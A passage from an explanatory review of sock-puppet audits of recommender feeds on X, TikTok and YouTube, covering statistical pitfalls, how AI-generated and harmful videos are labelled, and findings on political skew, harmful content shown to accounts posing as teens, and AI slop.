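Y is the outcome, such as the lift for toxic posts. S is a signal that X can see, such as a declared age, and s₁ and s₀ are two values of it. π is the rule for how the account behaves, in this study the persona's prompt, and E is the average over all the histories that could result. One persona, for example, was a man in Arizona aged 30 to 49. Under the plan, 20 of the persona's accounts had those details, 20 had a Texas internet address instead, 20 had a birth date that made them over 65, and 20 had a woman's name. All 80 had the same prompt, so any systematic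 difference in their feeds should come from X's response to the altered detail.

Averaged across personas, the signals had very little effect. Accounts with an older declared age got 0.8 percentage points more lift for toxic posts, and accounts in more urban states got 1.6 points less for polarising ones. Only these two of 18 results were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained so after correction for multiple testing. When each persona was tested separately, 26 of 252 results were significant, where chance alone would give about 13. Joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect. X may well respond to age, gender and location differently for different kinds of user, but the study can't reliably identify which users, and Morosini and colleagues present this part as exploratory.

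A bigger weakness of the amplification figures, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the two feeds draw on different pools of posts. Following contains only posts from accounts the user follows, while For You adds posts from the rest of X. If right-leaning posts were unusually common across X in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory, a For You feed that sampled the whole site at random could have contained more of them than the Following feed. The ratio therefore measures the difference between the two feeds, but not how much of that difference comes from ranking.

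X's suggestions also limited what the supposedly neutral baseline feed could contain. Before the experiment, each persona chose whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts, and all the accounts together followed only 13 more people during the experiment.

Results also depended on how long the accounts had been running. On the first day, amplification was 48.4% for polarising posts and −21.7% for left-leaning ones. Over the first week the figures were 32.8% and −6.2%, and they barely changed after that. Morosini and colleagues think X was adjusting to the new accounts. They take the later stability as a sign that browsing one feed did not affect the other, since that would have made the two feeds more alike. This is plausible, but the feeds could also have finished converging within the first week.

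Anyone repeating the audit now will need to change the baseline. NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches Following Feed on X* reported that X has since started using its chatbot Grok to rank the Following feed, and users have to select the chronological version. Social Media Today noted that neither feed is in chronological order when people log in. A script that opened the Following tab without selecting the chronological version would compare one ranked feed with another.

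### How much evidence is in 5,000 videos?

Feed audits produce large numbers of observations, but a thousand videos from one account are much less informative than one video from each of a thousand accounts. Whatever makes an account's feed unusual affects all its videos. Statisticians describe this with the within-account correlation, ρ, which is 0 if videos from the same account are no more alike than videos from different accounts, and 1 if they are all the same. With n videos in total and m from each account, the effective sample size is:

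effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In another invented example, ten accounts see 500 videos each and ρ is only 0.05. The effective sample size is 5,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.05), or about 193. If 30% of the videos are AI-generated, treating all 5,000 as independent gives a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, but accounting for the correlation raises it to about 6.5. Running the accounts for longer barely helps. With 1,000 videos each, the effective sample size rises only to 196, and with ten accounts and this correlation it can never pass 200. Doubling the number of accounts while keeping 500 videos each raises it to 385.

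In practice, the correlation ρ may well be higher, since two of Baumann and colleagues' identically configured accounts ended up with very different feeds. If ρ were 0.2, the 5,000 videos would provide about as much information as 50 independent ones.

Some published tests don't account for this problem. To compare different ways of signalling disinterest, Kaplan and colleagues combined 200 videos from each of two accounts and treated them as 400 independent observations. If ρ were 0.05, those 400 would carry about as much information as 37 independent ones. At the 99% level the researchers used, the gap between accounts that kept watching cooking videos and those that clicked "Not interested" would still be significant, but the smaller gap between watching and skipping would not. Their 15 further runs are better evidence that skipping works, since videos on the topic declined in every one.

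Morosini and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in their ratios more carefully, by repeatedly resampling whole personas, which is why the interval for toxic posts runs from 14.4% to 69.7% despite more than 200,000 exposures. But their comparison between the two political groups depends on only 14 personas, eight leaning left and six leaning right.

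## How do auditors decide what is AI-generated or harmful?

Auditors can get labels from human annotators, language models, purpose-built detectors, the platform's own "AI-generated" tags, and data that AI tools write into the files they produce. For AI video, none of these is reliable enough to use without a check. Running more accounts reduces the random error in an audit but doesn't correct wrong labels. A method that misses a third of AI-generated videos will still miss a third however many videos the accounts record.

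A labeller's sensitivity is the share of AI-generated items that it labels as AI-generated, and its specificity is the share of real items that it labels as real. An auditor needs both rates to judge a labeller's accuracy, since a program that called every video AI-generated would have a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 0%.

### Human annotators

Untrained viewers do little better than chance at identifying AI-generated video. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 made with AI tools, including Google's Veo 3. The viewers classified 60% correctly, compared with 50% by chance, and often mistook nature clips for AI-generated ones.

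Researchers who study AI content probably do better, though it is hard to say by how much. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, labelled 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by hand, with at least two people judging each post. When two coders judged whether a post was generated or manipulated, they agreed 83% of the time. Luck alone would have produced nearly 48% agreement, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which discounts it:

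kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They labelled a post as generated only when they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing AI-generated posts. The platform put an AI tag on five posts in which the coders found no clear signs.

A high kappa shows that coders agree, but they can agree on a wrong label. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, asked 20 reviewers to judge real footage of wars, disasters and other public events, mixed with about 16,000 clips that nine video generators had made from the opening frames of the same footage. For 633 of the generated clips, all five people who reviewed the clip wrongly agreed that it was real.

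### Language models and detectors

Liang and colleagues also tested software on these clips, which were short and silent.

| Labeller | Generated clips flagged as AI | Real clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 60.3% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | about 52–55% | about 25–28% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 2.9–4.4% | under 1% |
| Seven standard detectors, average | 2.8–7.5%, depending on the generator | 5% (set by the researchers) |
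| Skyra, a language model trained to detect AI video | 16–73%, depending on the generator | 13% |

Gemini did slightly worse than people, and GPT-5.5 called almost everything real. Both companies have since released newer models, which may do better. People's accuracy also varied widely by generator. Reviewers caught 75.8% of the clips from the open-source OmniWeaving but only 40.7% of those from the commercial Seedance 2.0. An audit that relies on people will therefore tend to undercount the output of the best generators.

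The standard detectors had done much better on earlier test sets, where individual detectors scored a random AI clip above a random real one between 68% and 99% of the time. On the new clips they averaged between 44% and 57%, depending on the generator, and 50% is guessing. Skyra did better, partly because it tended to flag clips that lasted about five seconds. It caught 96.4% of one generator's clips when they were all about that length, but 33.8% when the lengths varied. Replacing the timestamps in its instructions with frame numbers removed nearly all of this preference, which probably arose because AI clips in its training data often ended at exactly five seconds.

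Sharing a video makes detection harder still. Liang and colleagues compressed and shrank some clips, lowered their frame rate and added a news badge, as might happen when people repost them. Models trained to detect AI video then caught only 1.4% of the generated clips, down from 46.0%. Visible watermarks help, but people can remove them. In *RobustSora* (2025), the share of AI videos caught by each of ten detectors fell by 5–8 percentage points once the watermarks were gone. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), writing for the news-rating company NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed to recognise unwatermarked videos from OpenAI's Sora as AI-made 78–95% of the time.

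Language models are much better at recognising what a video is about, provided they get enough of its content. In *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025) used one to identify the partisan leaning of TikTok videos. Its agreement with human coders had a kappa of 0.44 when it read captions and 0.74 when it read speech transcripts. Kaplan and colleagues classified videos by topic and reported kappas of 0.92–0.96 when they checked their classifier with human raters. But it found only 79% of the videos on one topic, so the count for that topic is probably too low.

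Automated labels can also agree closely with manual checks because the classifier used information that a feed audit won't have. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) sorted misleading posts on X with keywords and a language model, and their labels for AI-generated videos agreed with manual checks 87% of the time. But the model could read the notes that X users had written to correct the posts, and about half of the notes on AI videos mentioned AI. When the same researchers tested detectors on the images alone, the detectors performed worse as generators improved. An auditor who used one detector for several years might therefore report a fall in AI content when only the detector's accuracy had fallen.

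Researchers can also get the result they want by trying different models and prompts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that conclusions based on language-model labels were wrong about a third of the time, even with strong models. Most of these errors were failures to detect a real effect. But a researcher who chose among the study's models and prompts could have reported an effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing the model and prompt before they see any results.

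### Platform tags and provenance data

Auditors can use the platform's own AI tags, which takes less work than labelling thousands of videos themselves, but many AI posts have no tag. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube for an audit it published in October 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

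Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools, and the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 resulting posts, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 and X seven. The samples are small and the tests used different files, so Instagram's improvement may be smaller than it looks.

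Many of these failures involve provenance data, the information in a file about where it came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A tool that follows it attaches a record of how it made or edited the file, and a platform can read the record and add a tag. This works only if both use the same format. IPTC, the press industry's standards body, reports in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* that Meta's tool recorded AI use in an older metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not appear to read. Instagram seemed to read that field but not C2PA records, which Google and OpenAI use.

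An auditor who downloads a video from a feed usually can't check its provenance data, because platforms strip most of it after upload. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the marks recognised by Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools mostly survived upload. Such a tool can confirm that its company's generator made a clip, but a negative result doesn't rule out other companies' generators. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 AI companies in August 2026 and found that seven had no public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

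Tags would undercount AI content even if platforms read every signal. Instagram doesn't require creators to label images, and X doesn't require them to label anything. A dishonest creator can remove the metadata. A puppet that records the screen would also miss tags that appear only in a post's description, as 40% of Instagram's tags and 18% of YouTube's did. In searches on subjects such as war, elections and migration, Rijsbosch and colleagues identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 had a platform tag.

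Auditors also cannot assume that a rise in tags means a rise in AI content. YouTube began automatically detecting and labelling realistic AI videos in May 2026 but did not disclose its method, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. Rijsbosch and colleagues then found a sharp increase in tags on videos uploaded from July. More AI uploads, better detection or both could explain the increase.

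### Correcting for a faulty labeller

If auditors know how often a labeller errs, they can correct the total without knowing which labels are wrong. The labelled share consists of AI-generated items that the labeller caught and real items that it flagged by mistake:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for labels from language models:

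true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 labels 30% of a recommended feed and 10% of a baseline feed as AI-generated. Correcting for the classifier's errors gives shares of (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 33.3% and (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 6.7%. The recommended feed therefore has five times as much AI content as the baseline, although the classifier labeled only three times as much. Most of the difference between these ratios comes from false positives in the baseline feed. Of every 1,000 videos there, about 67 are AI-generated and the classifier catches 53, but it also flags 47 of the other 933.

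Small errors in the two rates can change the corrected ratio a lot. An auditor who tested the classifier on only 100 real videos could easily measure a specificity of 0.95 when the true value was 0.93. Using 0.93 changes the shares to 31.5% and 4.1%, a ratio of nearly eight.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula divides by their sum minus 1. For Liang and colleagues' human reviewers, that divisor is about 0.375, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of 2.7 points in the corrected share. For GPT-5.5, the same error becomes more than 20 points.

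To measure the two rates, auditors need some videos whose origin is certain. Hand labelling can't provide these if people mistake good fakes for real footage. Auditors can generate their own clips instead, but these may be easier or harder to spot than the ones in a feed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) adds that if widely seen items are harder to label, rates measured on a convenient test sample will give the wrong correction.

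Classifier errors are most misleading when they differ between the groups an audit compares. Suppose AI videos make up 20% of two feeds, but one feed contains mostly crude cartoons and the other mostly realistic clips. The classifier catches 90% of the AI videos in the first and 60% in the second, and wrongly flags 5% of real videos in both. The measured shares are then 22% and 16%, so the first feed appears to have 38% more AI content when the true shares are equal. Correcting both with the average sensitivity of 75% widens the false gap to 55%, with estimates of 24.3% and 15.7%. Auditors need to measure the errors separately for each feed.

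Platform tags have the same problem. If AI content were equally common on Instagram and X, and each platform tagged it at the rate found in Rijsbosch and colleagues' upload test, counting tags would make it look twice as common on Instagram.

### Why "harmful" is harder

Whether a generator made a clip is usually a question of fact, but harm depends on who watches the video, what surrounds it and whose definition the auditor uses. Kaplan and colleagues included fitness among their topics because such feeds often expose viewers to extreme dieting and body-shaming, which earlier research links to poor body image. Most of this content is legal. One dieting video may do nothing to most viewers, but hundreds in a row could hurt a teenager with an eating disorder, and auditors can't capture that effect by labelling each video separately.

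Auditors often use a category that is narrower than "AI-generated" or "harmful" and that they can measure. Biswas and colleagues define toxicity as rude or disrespectful language, so a calm lie about election fraud would not count, while an angry and accurate complaint might. Rijsbosch and colleagues looked for deepfakes as the European Commission's guidelines define them. Under that definition, content must resemble something that exists or plausibly could, and must falsely appear authentic. A realistic clip of an invented person walking down a street qualifies. The researchers also found potentially harmful posts that fell outside the definition, such as stylised depictions of politicians. Their coders agreed only moderately on some parts of the definition, with kappas from 0.49 to 0.67.

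Seriously harmful posts are rarer than AI-generated ones, so false alarms matter more. If 0.5% of videos break a rule, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 1.4% of all videos, nearly three times the true share.

Definitions also change over time. The Commission published its guidelines only in July 2026, and platforms often revise their own rules, so two audits a year apart may count different things under the same name. Auditors can save the videos and relabel them under the new definition. But Rijsbosch and colleagues published their labels without the videos because of EU copyright and privacy law. Four of the deepfakes they found disappeared from Instagram and TikTok within weeks.

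## What have audits found about political and harmful content?

Much of the early work on political recommendations tested the accusation that YouTube leads viewers step by step from moderate videos to extreme ones. The results conflicted. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues attributed this to differences in method in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Some auditors had used puppets with no viewing history, which can't show what YouTube recommends to a committed partisan. Others had studied real users' records, which can't separate the algorithm's suggestions from people's own choices. Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 puppets as a compromise.

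Each puppet watched 100 videos for 30 seconds apiece, all from one of five political groups ranging from very left to very right. To sort the videos, the researchers looked at who had shared them on Twitter. They counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) the sharers followed, and calculated:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A video scores −1 if its sharers followed only the left-wing accounts and +1 if they followed only the right-wing ones. After training, the researchers recorded each puppet's homepage, then had the puppet follow YouTube's "up next" suggestions from a starting video.

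The homepages reflected the puppets' training. The first video was very left for 58.0% of the very-left puppets and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Across the eight videos visible without scrolling, those figures fell to 33.6% and 48.0%. Puppets trained on centrist videos got a different mix, so the differences reflect personalisation. Their first video was right or very right 44.4% of the time and centrist only 30.1% of the time. This doesn't establish that YouTube amplified the right, because the audit didn't measure how much right-wing video YouTube had available to recommend.

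As the puppets followed the suggestions, the videos became slightly more extreme. The share of videos from channels that earlier researchers had classed as problematic, such as those promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory, also grew but never passed 2.5%. More than 36% of the puppets received at least one such recommendation, according to the paper's abstract (its introduction says 32%). The 2.5% and 36% figures both measure prevalence, and both can be true because each puppet saw many suggestions. An account that sees 20 suggestions, each with a 2% chance of coming from a problematic channel, has a 33% chance of seeing at least one. The 36% were puppets that accepted whatever YouTube played next, though the paper calls them "users".

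Work since then has not settled which way YouTube leans. Another 2023 audit, by a team at New York University Abu Dhabi, found a left-leaning skew in American political recommendations, as the team notes in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. It is also unclear where the platform's short-video feed, YouTube Shorts, leads viewers. Pecher and colleagues cite a large study of Shorts about the South China Sea and Taiwan's presidential election, in which the recommendations quickly moved to entertainment. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study that used ten accounts to examine what boys and young men see. It found that 61.5% of the content on Shorts was problematic, a category that included misogyny and racism, compared with 34.7% on TikTok.

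### TikTok in the 2024 US election

TikTok users have little direct say over which video plays next, so the algorithm's effect is easier to isolate. The same Abu Dhabi team (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues) used this to test whether the For You feed treated the two main American parties alike. Their paper, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

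Every week from 30 April to early November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new TikTok accounts on factory-reset phones. They used false GPS positions and their own VPN servers to make the accounts appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each state had three accounts trained on Democratic videos and three on Republican ones, and Georgia had three more with no training. A trained account spent a day watching up to 400 videos from channels aligned with its party. For the next six days it watched whatever the For You feed played, ten videos at a time, pausing an hour between batches to avoid bot detection. Of the 567 runs, 323 met the team's standard for inclusion. Many others ended when TikTok shut down the account or the phone lost its connection, and the team lost weeks of data from Texas. The remaining accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations.

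Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more content that favoured their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did. Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more content that favoured the other side. Both figures compare the two groups with each other, so neither means that TikTok showed 11.5% more Republican videos overall. They are best read as percentage points, because the preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), defines bias as the difference between the two groups' recommendation rates. These invented feeds would produce both gaps:

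| Share of political videos | Favours the account's side | Favours the other side | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican-trained accounts | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Democratic-trained accounts | 48.5% | 27.5% | 24% |

The study therefore found that personalisation was lopsided, since after the same amount of partisan viewing, Republican accounts were shown more content that matched their politics than Democratic accounts were. It did not measure amplification relative to uploads. It identified 75 Republican-aligned and 56 Democratic-aligned channels, but drew them largely from videos that TikTok had already recommended.

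Much of the skew came from videos attacking the party an account supported. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time. The opposing material was concentrated in immigration, crime and foreign policy for Democratic accounts, and in abortion for Republican accounts.

The popularity of Republican videos does not seem to fully explain the skew in the feeds. Republican channels in the sample did have higher median follower and like counts. Biswas and colleagues also found that toxic and partisan videos drew more engagement during the 2024 campaign, and that posts about immigration and election fraud drew a lot of attention. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 counterfactual models to estimate how skewed the feeds would have been if engagement alone explained the difference, using measures such as likes, comments,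 shares and follower counts. The observed skew was substantially larger than every model predicted.

This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, but public counts are a poor measure of what TikTok ranks on. TikTok says it gives heavy weight to whether people finish a video, and outsiders can't see completion rates. If Republican videos held viewers longer than Democratic videos with the same number of likes, a neutral ranking rule could still produce a skew. Controlling for likes may also remove some of the bias the team was looking for, because videos that TikTok recommends widely collect more likes.

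The researchers matched the training channels by followers and total likes, but the Republican ones were more often independent creators and the Democratic ones more often the official accounts of politicians. TikTok may find it easier to supply more videos from independent creators. The labels also cover only part of what the accounts saw, because three language models judged each video from its English transcript and only about 26% of the recommendations had one (roughly 74,000, including non-political videos that the team later excluded). The team found no significant difference in partisan mix between videos with and without transcripts, but it would still have missed messages carried by images or tone of voice.

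The researchers say they can't tell whether the skew was deliberate, a result of how the system responds to what people post, or both. The test accounts were also only a week old, and the audit stopped after 11 November, when TikTok stepped up its bot detection. A survey of 1,008 American TikTok users gave the audit some outside support, since Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing content that favoured their own side. But people's reports of their feeds can't separate the algorithm's effect from that of their own viewing choices.

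### How much politics does TikTok show?

*Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) reports very little political content in TikTok feeds, which makes a partisan skew matter less. The researchers ran about 200 accounts around the same election and recorded 217,064 different videos. Even accounts that engaged only with news and politics received, on average, fewer than 0.30 news videos and 1.60 other political videos per browsing session. Far more of the election content came from ordinary users than from news organisations. These figures measure prevalence, but comparing accounts with different interests also suggests that personalisation towards news was weak.

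*How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025) found somewhat similar results. It also used about 200 puppets, which followed mixes ranging from ten lifestyle influencers and two news channels to two influencers and ten news channels. Puppets that followed more news channels saw more campaign posts, but there was rough evidence that TikTok recommended campaign posts to every group because they were popular.

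Pecher and colleagues found the opposite in September 2025. In their TikTok audit, US politics filled most of the feed for accounts that showed an interest in it, while other contentious subjects almost disappeared. They trained 32 accounts, eight on each of four topics, with four accounts taking each side. The accounts liked and bookmarked cooking videos and videos that matched their topic and stance, and skipped everything else.

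| Topic | Videos on the topic, all eight accounts | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccines | 126 | Cooking passed half of the feed only towards the end |
| Flat earth | 735 | The topic grew at first, then cooking dominated after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics held at roughly 60–80%, with cooking at about 25% |

When the researchers trained another 32 accounts on both cooking and a contentious topic, cooking dominated from the start. Repeating the training on the contentious topic after three days barely changed this.

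The popularity of cooking doesn't fully explain the pattern. Hashtags about vaccines and US politics were about equally popular, yet TikTok treated the two subjects very differently. The company may be limiting misinformation, which would explain why accounts trained on anti-vaccine videos saw only about two vaccine videos each. But that doesn't explain the results for climate change or flat earth. Half the climate accounts were trained on videos supporting climate action, and they also saw almost no climate videos. Accounts trained on videos debunking flat earth received about eight flat-earth videos each, so nearly all of the 735 went to accounts trained on videos promoting the theory.

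These findings are evidence of personalisation, with cooking as the comparison topic. The design had no untrained accounts and no measure of uploads, so it can't show that TikTok amplifies politics relative to what people post. Cooking was also the only harmless interest available to the accounts, whereas real users have many.

Pecher and colleagues disagree with Ibrahim and colleagues about partisan skew. In the Pecher audit, accounts trained on one side of US politics mostly received videos from that side, with no significant difference between left and right. In January 2026 the researchers ran four more accounts that liked both sides equally. On a scale from −1 (every political video opposes right-wing politics) to +1 (every one supports it), these feeds started at about −0.7 and drifted to −0.8. If the scale is a simple difference in shares, the feeds went from about 85% left-leaning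 to 90%. Four accounts over nine days are weak evidence of a general tendency, and the researchers note that events in the United States at the time could explain the result.

### Does "Not interested" work?

TikTok users can press "Not interested" on videos they dislike, but the button is hidden in the share menu or behind a long press on the video. Kaplan and colleagues found that pressing it cut cooking videos to less than a fifth of the level shown to accounts that kept watching them. They then tested whether the button worked for potentially harmful topics and whether its effect lasted.

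They repeated the test five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In 10 of the 15 runs the button removed significantly more of the topic than skipping its videos did. In the other five, skipping worked about as well.

After showing no interest in the topic for 200 videos, some accounts started watching it again while otherwise identical ones kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a "relapse" if the account that had resumed watching saw significantly more of the topic over the next 200 videos.

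| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button's effect therefore lasted longer than that of skipping, but TikTok could still override it. Whether that is a fault depends on the topic. Someone who goes back to watching cooking videos probably wants more of them, and a feed that didn't adapt would be annoying. For someone trying to stop gambling, one lapse could bring the betting videos back. The individual counts are rough, because the significance test again treated videos from one account as independent.

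This is a clean test of personalisation but weaker evidence about users. Real people might find a new interest to replace the old one, or tire of marking every matching video, but the puppets did neither. Kaplan and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict people who complain that the button is useless. A statistically significant drop can still leave more of the topic than a person wants to see.

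### Accounts that pose as children

Most social media platforms rely on the age users declare at sign-up, so auditors can easily vary a puppet's age. Eltaher and colleagues registered accounts as 13- and 18-year-olds on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Some accounts only scrolled through recommendations, while others also searched for keywords. The researchers then labelled 3,000 videos by hand by type and severity of harm.

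On all three platforms, accounts registered as 13-year-olds saw more harmful videos than those registered as 18-year-olds. Between 7.8% and 15% of the younger accounts' videos were harmful, compared with 4.7–8.3% for the older accounts, and most of the harm was of low severity. The gap was widest on YouTube, where 15% of the videos recommended to the younger scrolling accounts were harmful, compared with 8.17% for the older ones. The younger accounts also reached their first harmful video within three to five minutes, while the older ones took about nine.

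Each of these percentages is a prevalence figure, and the difference between the ages tests how platforms respond to a declared age. The direction of the difference is surprising, because platforms say they restrict what minors can see. But the study had only two accounts for each combination of age, platform and way of browsing. (That would make 24 accounts, although the paper says 20.) With the modest within-account correlation of 0.05 used earlier, two accounts provide at most as much information as 40 independent videos, however long they run. Fifteen per cent of 40 is six videos, and 8.17% is about three. The agreement across three platforms is stronger evidence than the gap on any one of them.

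Campaign groups, by contrast, usually have their accounts show an interest in the worrying subject. Eltaher and colleagues describe how Amnesty International created 40 TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-olds. Within five to six hours, nearly half the videos shown to the accounts that expressed interest in mental health were potentially harmful.

The most recent example is *The Looks Trap*, published in December 2026 by the Center for Countering Digital Harm. It concerns "looksmaxxing", a trend in which young men try to change their appearance through severe diets, unregulated drugs and other drastic methods. According to *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts* (Faisal, 2026), the centre registered six accounts as 13-year-old boys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. The accounts paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and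 muscle building. Over two hours of scrolling, TikTok recommended 6,781 posts to them.

*Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a Center for Countering Digital Harm web page that asks readers to write to Congress, reports that one account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes and another received suicide or self-harm content within five. The centre judged that, by the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules. Faisal adds that three of the six accounts ended up with a run of suicide and self-harm posts and one saw none. TikTok replied that the experiment did not reflect how teenagers typically use the app.

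The centre also reports a 19-fold increase in suicide and self-harm recommendations. Faisal describes this as the change from the first hour to the second, but according to the centre's page, it came after the researchers had "simulated worsening body anxiety". If the accounts changed their behaviour partway through, the increase reflects both TikTok's response and the researchers' own escalation. The centre could have separated the two by having some accounts behave the same way throughout. The increase is also hard to interpret without the counts, since a rise from one post to 19 and a rise from 20 to 380 are both 19-fold.

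### What a handful of accounts can show

An audit with only six accounts can disprove a general claim. If TikTok's safeguards are supposed to keep self-harm posts away from 13-year-olds, one account registered as a 13-year-old that receives them shows that the safeguards sometimes fail, even if the account isn't typical. The audit can also give regulators specific posts to ask the company about.

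It can't show how often children have this experience. Three accounts out of six is 50%, but the 95% interval around that figure runs from about 12% to 88%, and even this applies only to accounts that behave as these did. The proportion of teenagers affected in this way depends on two quantities:

share affected = share who behave this way × share of those who then get such a feed

The centre's test is informative only about the second. If 2% of 13-year-old boys lingered on these videos and half of them got a similar feed, 1% would be affected. That is rare, but it amounts to 10,000 boys in every million. Estimating the first quantity requires data from real users.

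This kind of test also can't establish that TikTok promotes harmful topics more than other topics. Accounts that linger on any subject tend to get more of it, and Kaplan and colleagues' trained account got several times as many cooking videos as the untrained one. To test whether harmful topics were treated differently, the centre would have needed similar accounts that lingered on something harmless. Accounts registered as adults would have shown whether age affected what TikTok recommended. Without either comparison, the centre's figures measure prevalence under one pattern of behaviour. The speed of the change may partly reflect how clear that pattern was. The accounts got through a post about every six seconds on average, so a pause on a video about muscles would have stood out.

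The meaning of a reported rate also depends on how the counted content is described. The same organisation, then called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, ran a similar test in 2022 and reported in *TikTok bombards teens with self harm and eating disorder content within minutes* (2022) that TikTok served harmful content to the test accounts every 39 seconds. Eltaher and colleagues describe the same figure as the rate of content about mental health and body image. A video in which a teenager talks about recovering from an eating disorder would fit the second description but probably not the first.

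### Where the audits agree and conflict

Nearly all the audits that trained their accounts found that the feed followed the training, often within hours. The main exception is Ge and colleagues' news accounts. The evidence suggests that recommenders do not push every user towards extreme content on every subject. YouTube's suggestions became only slightly more extreme, and TikTok's moved from climate change and vaccines to cooking. Seriously harmful content seems to make up a small share of recommendations but reach a large minority of accounts, with a few receiving a great deal of it. An average across accounts can therefore look reassuring even when some users' feeds are very bad.

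The audits conflict most on politics. Ibrahim and colleagues found a Republican skew on TikTok in 2024. Pecher and colleagues found equal treatment of the two sides in 2025 and a left-leaning drift in four accounts in early 2026. Both skews ran against the party that held the White House at the time, possibly because attacks on the government attract the most attention. Of these researchers, only Morosini and colleagues measured political amplification, by comparing X's algorithmic feed with a chronological one. They found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning posts even in left-leaning accounts' feeds.

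Audits also differ on how much politics TikTok shows to people who want it, from a couple of videos per session in Ge and colleagues' audit to most of the feed in Pecher and colleagues'. The two teams trained their accounts differently and worked about a year apart.

Findings are equally mixed on whether children see more harmful content than adults. Eltaher and colleagues found that they do on all three platforms, while Pecher and colleagues cite a study that found no difference between youth and adult accounts on TikTok. Even that result is awkward for TikTok, which says it protects minors, because accounts registered as children should see less harmful content.

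## What have audits found about AI-generated content?

Sock-puppet audits have found much less about AI-generated content than about politics or harmful videos. The most widely quoted figures come from Kapwing, a video-editing company, which scrolled through the feed of one new account on each of two platforms and counted the AI slop. Other researchers have counted AI content in search results, in the output of accounts that mass-produce it, and in samples of widely viewed posts. These counts measure how common AI content is. As of December 2026, no published academic puppet audit seems to have compared the AI share of a recommended feed with a baseline, so outsiders don't know whether recommenders amplify AI content.

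### Kapwing's two new accounts

For its *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025, Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and counted 104 AI-generated videos (21%) among the first 500 Shorts. It also classed 165 of the Shorts (33%) as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical clips that are often made with AI. For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, it opened a new TikTok account in May 2026 and counted 294 AI slop videos (59%) among the first 500.

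The TikTok count is probably accurate enough to show that most of that feed was AI slop. If a fifth of the 294 videos were actually made by humans, the share would still be 47%, and any convincing AI clips the tester missed would raise it.

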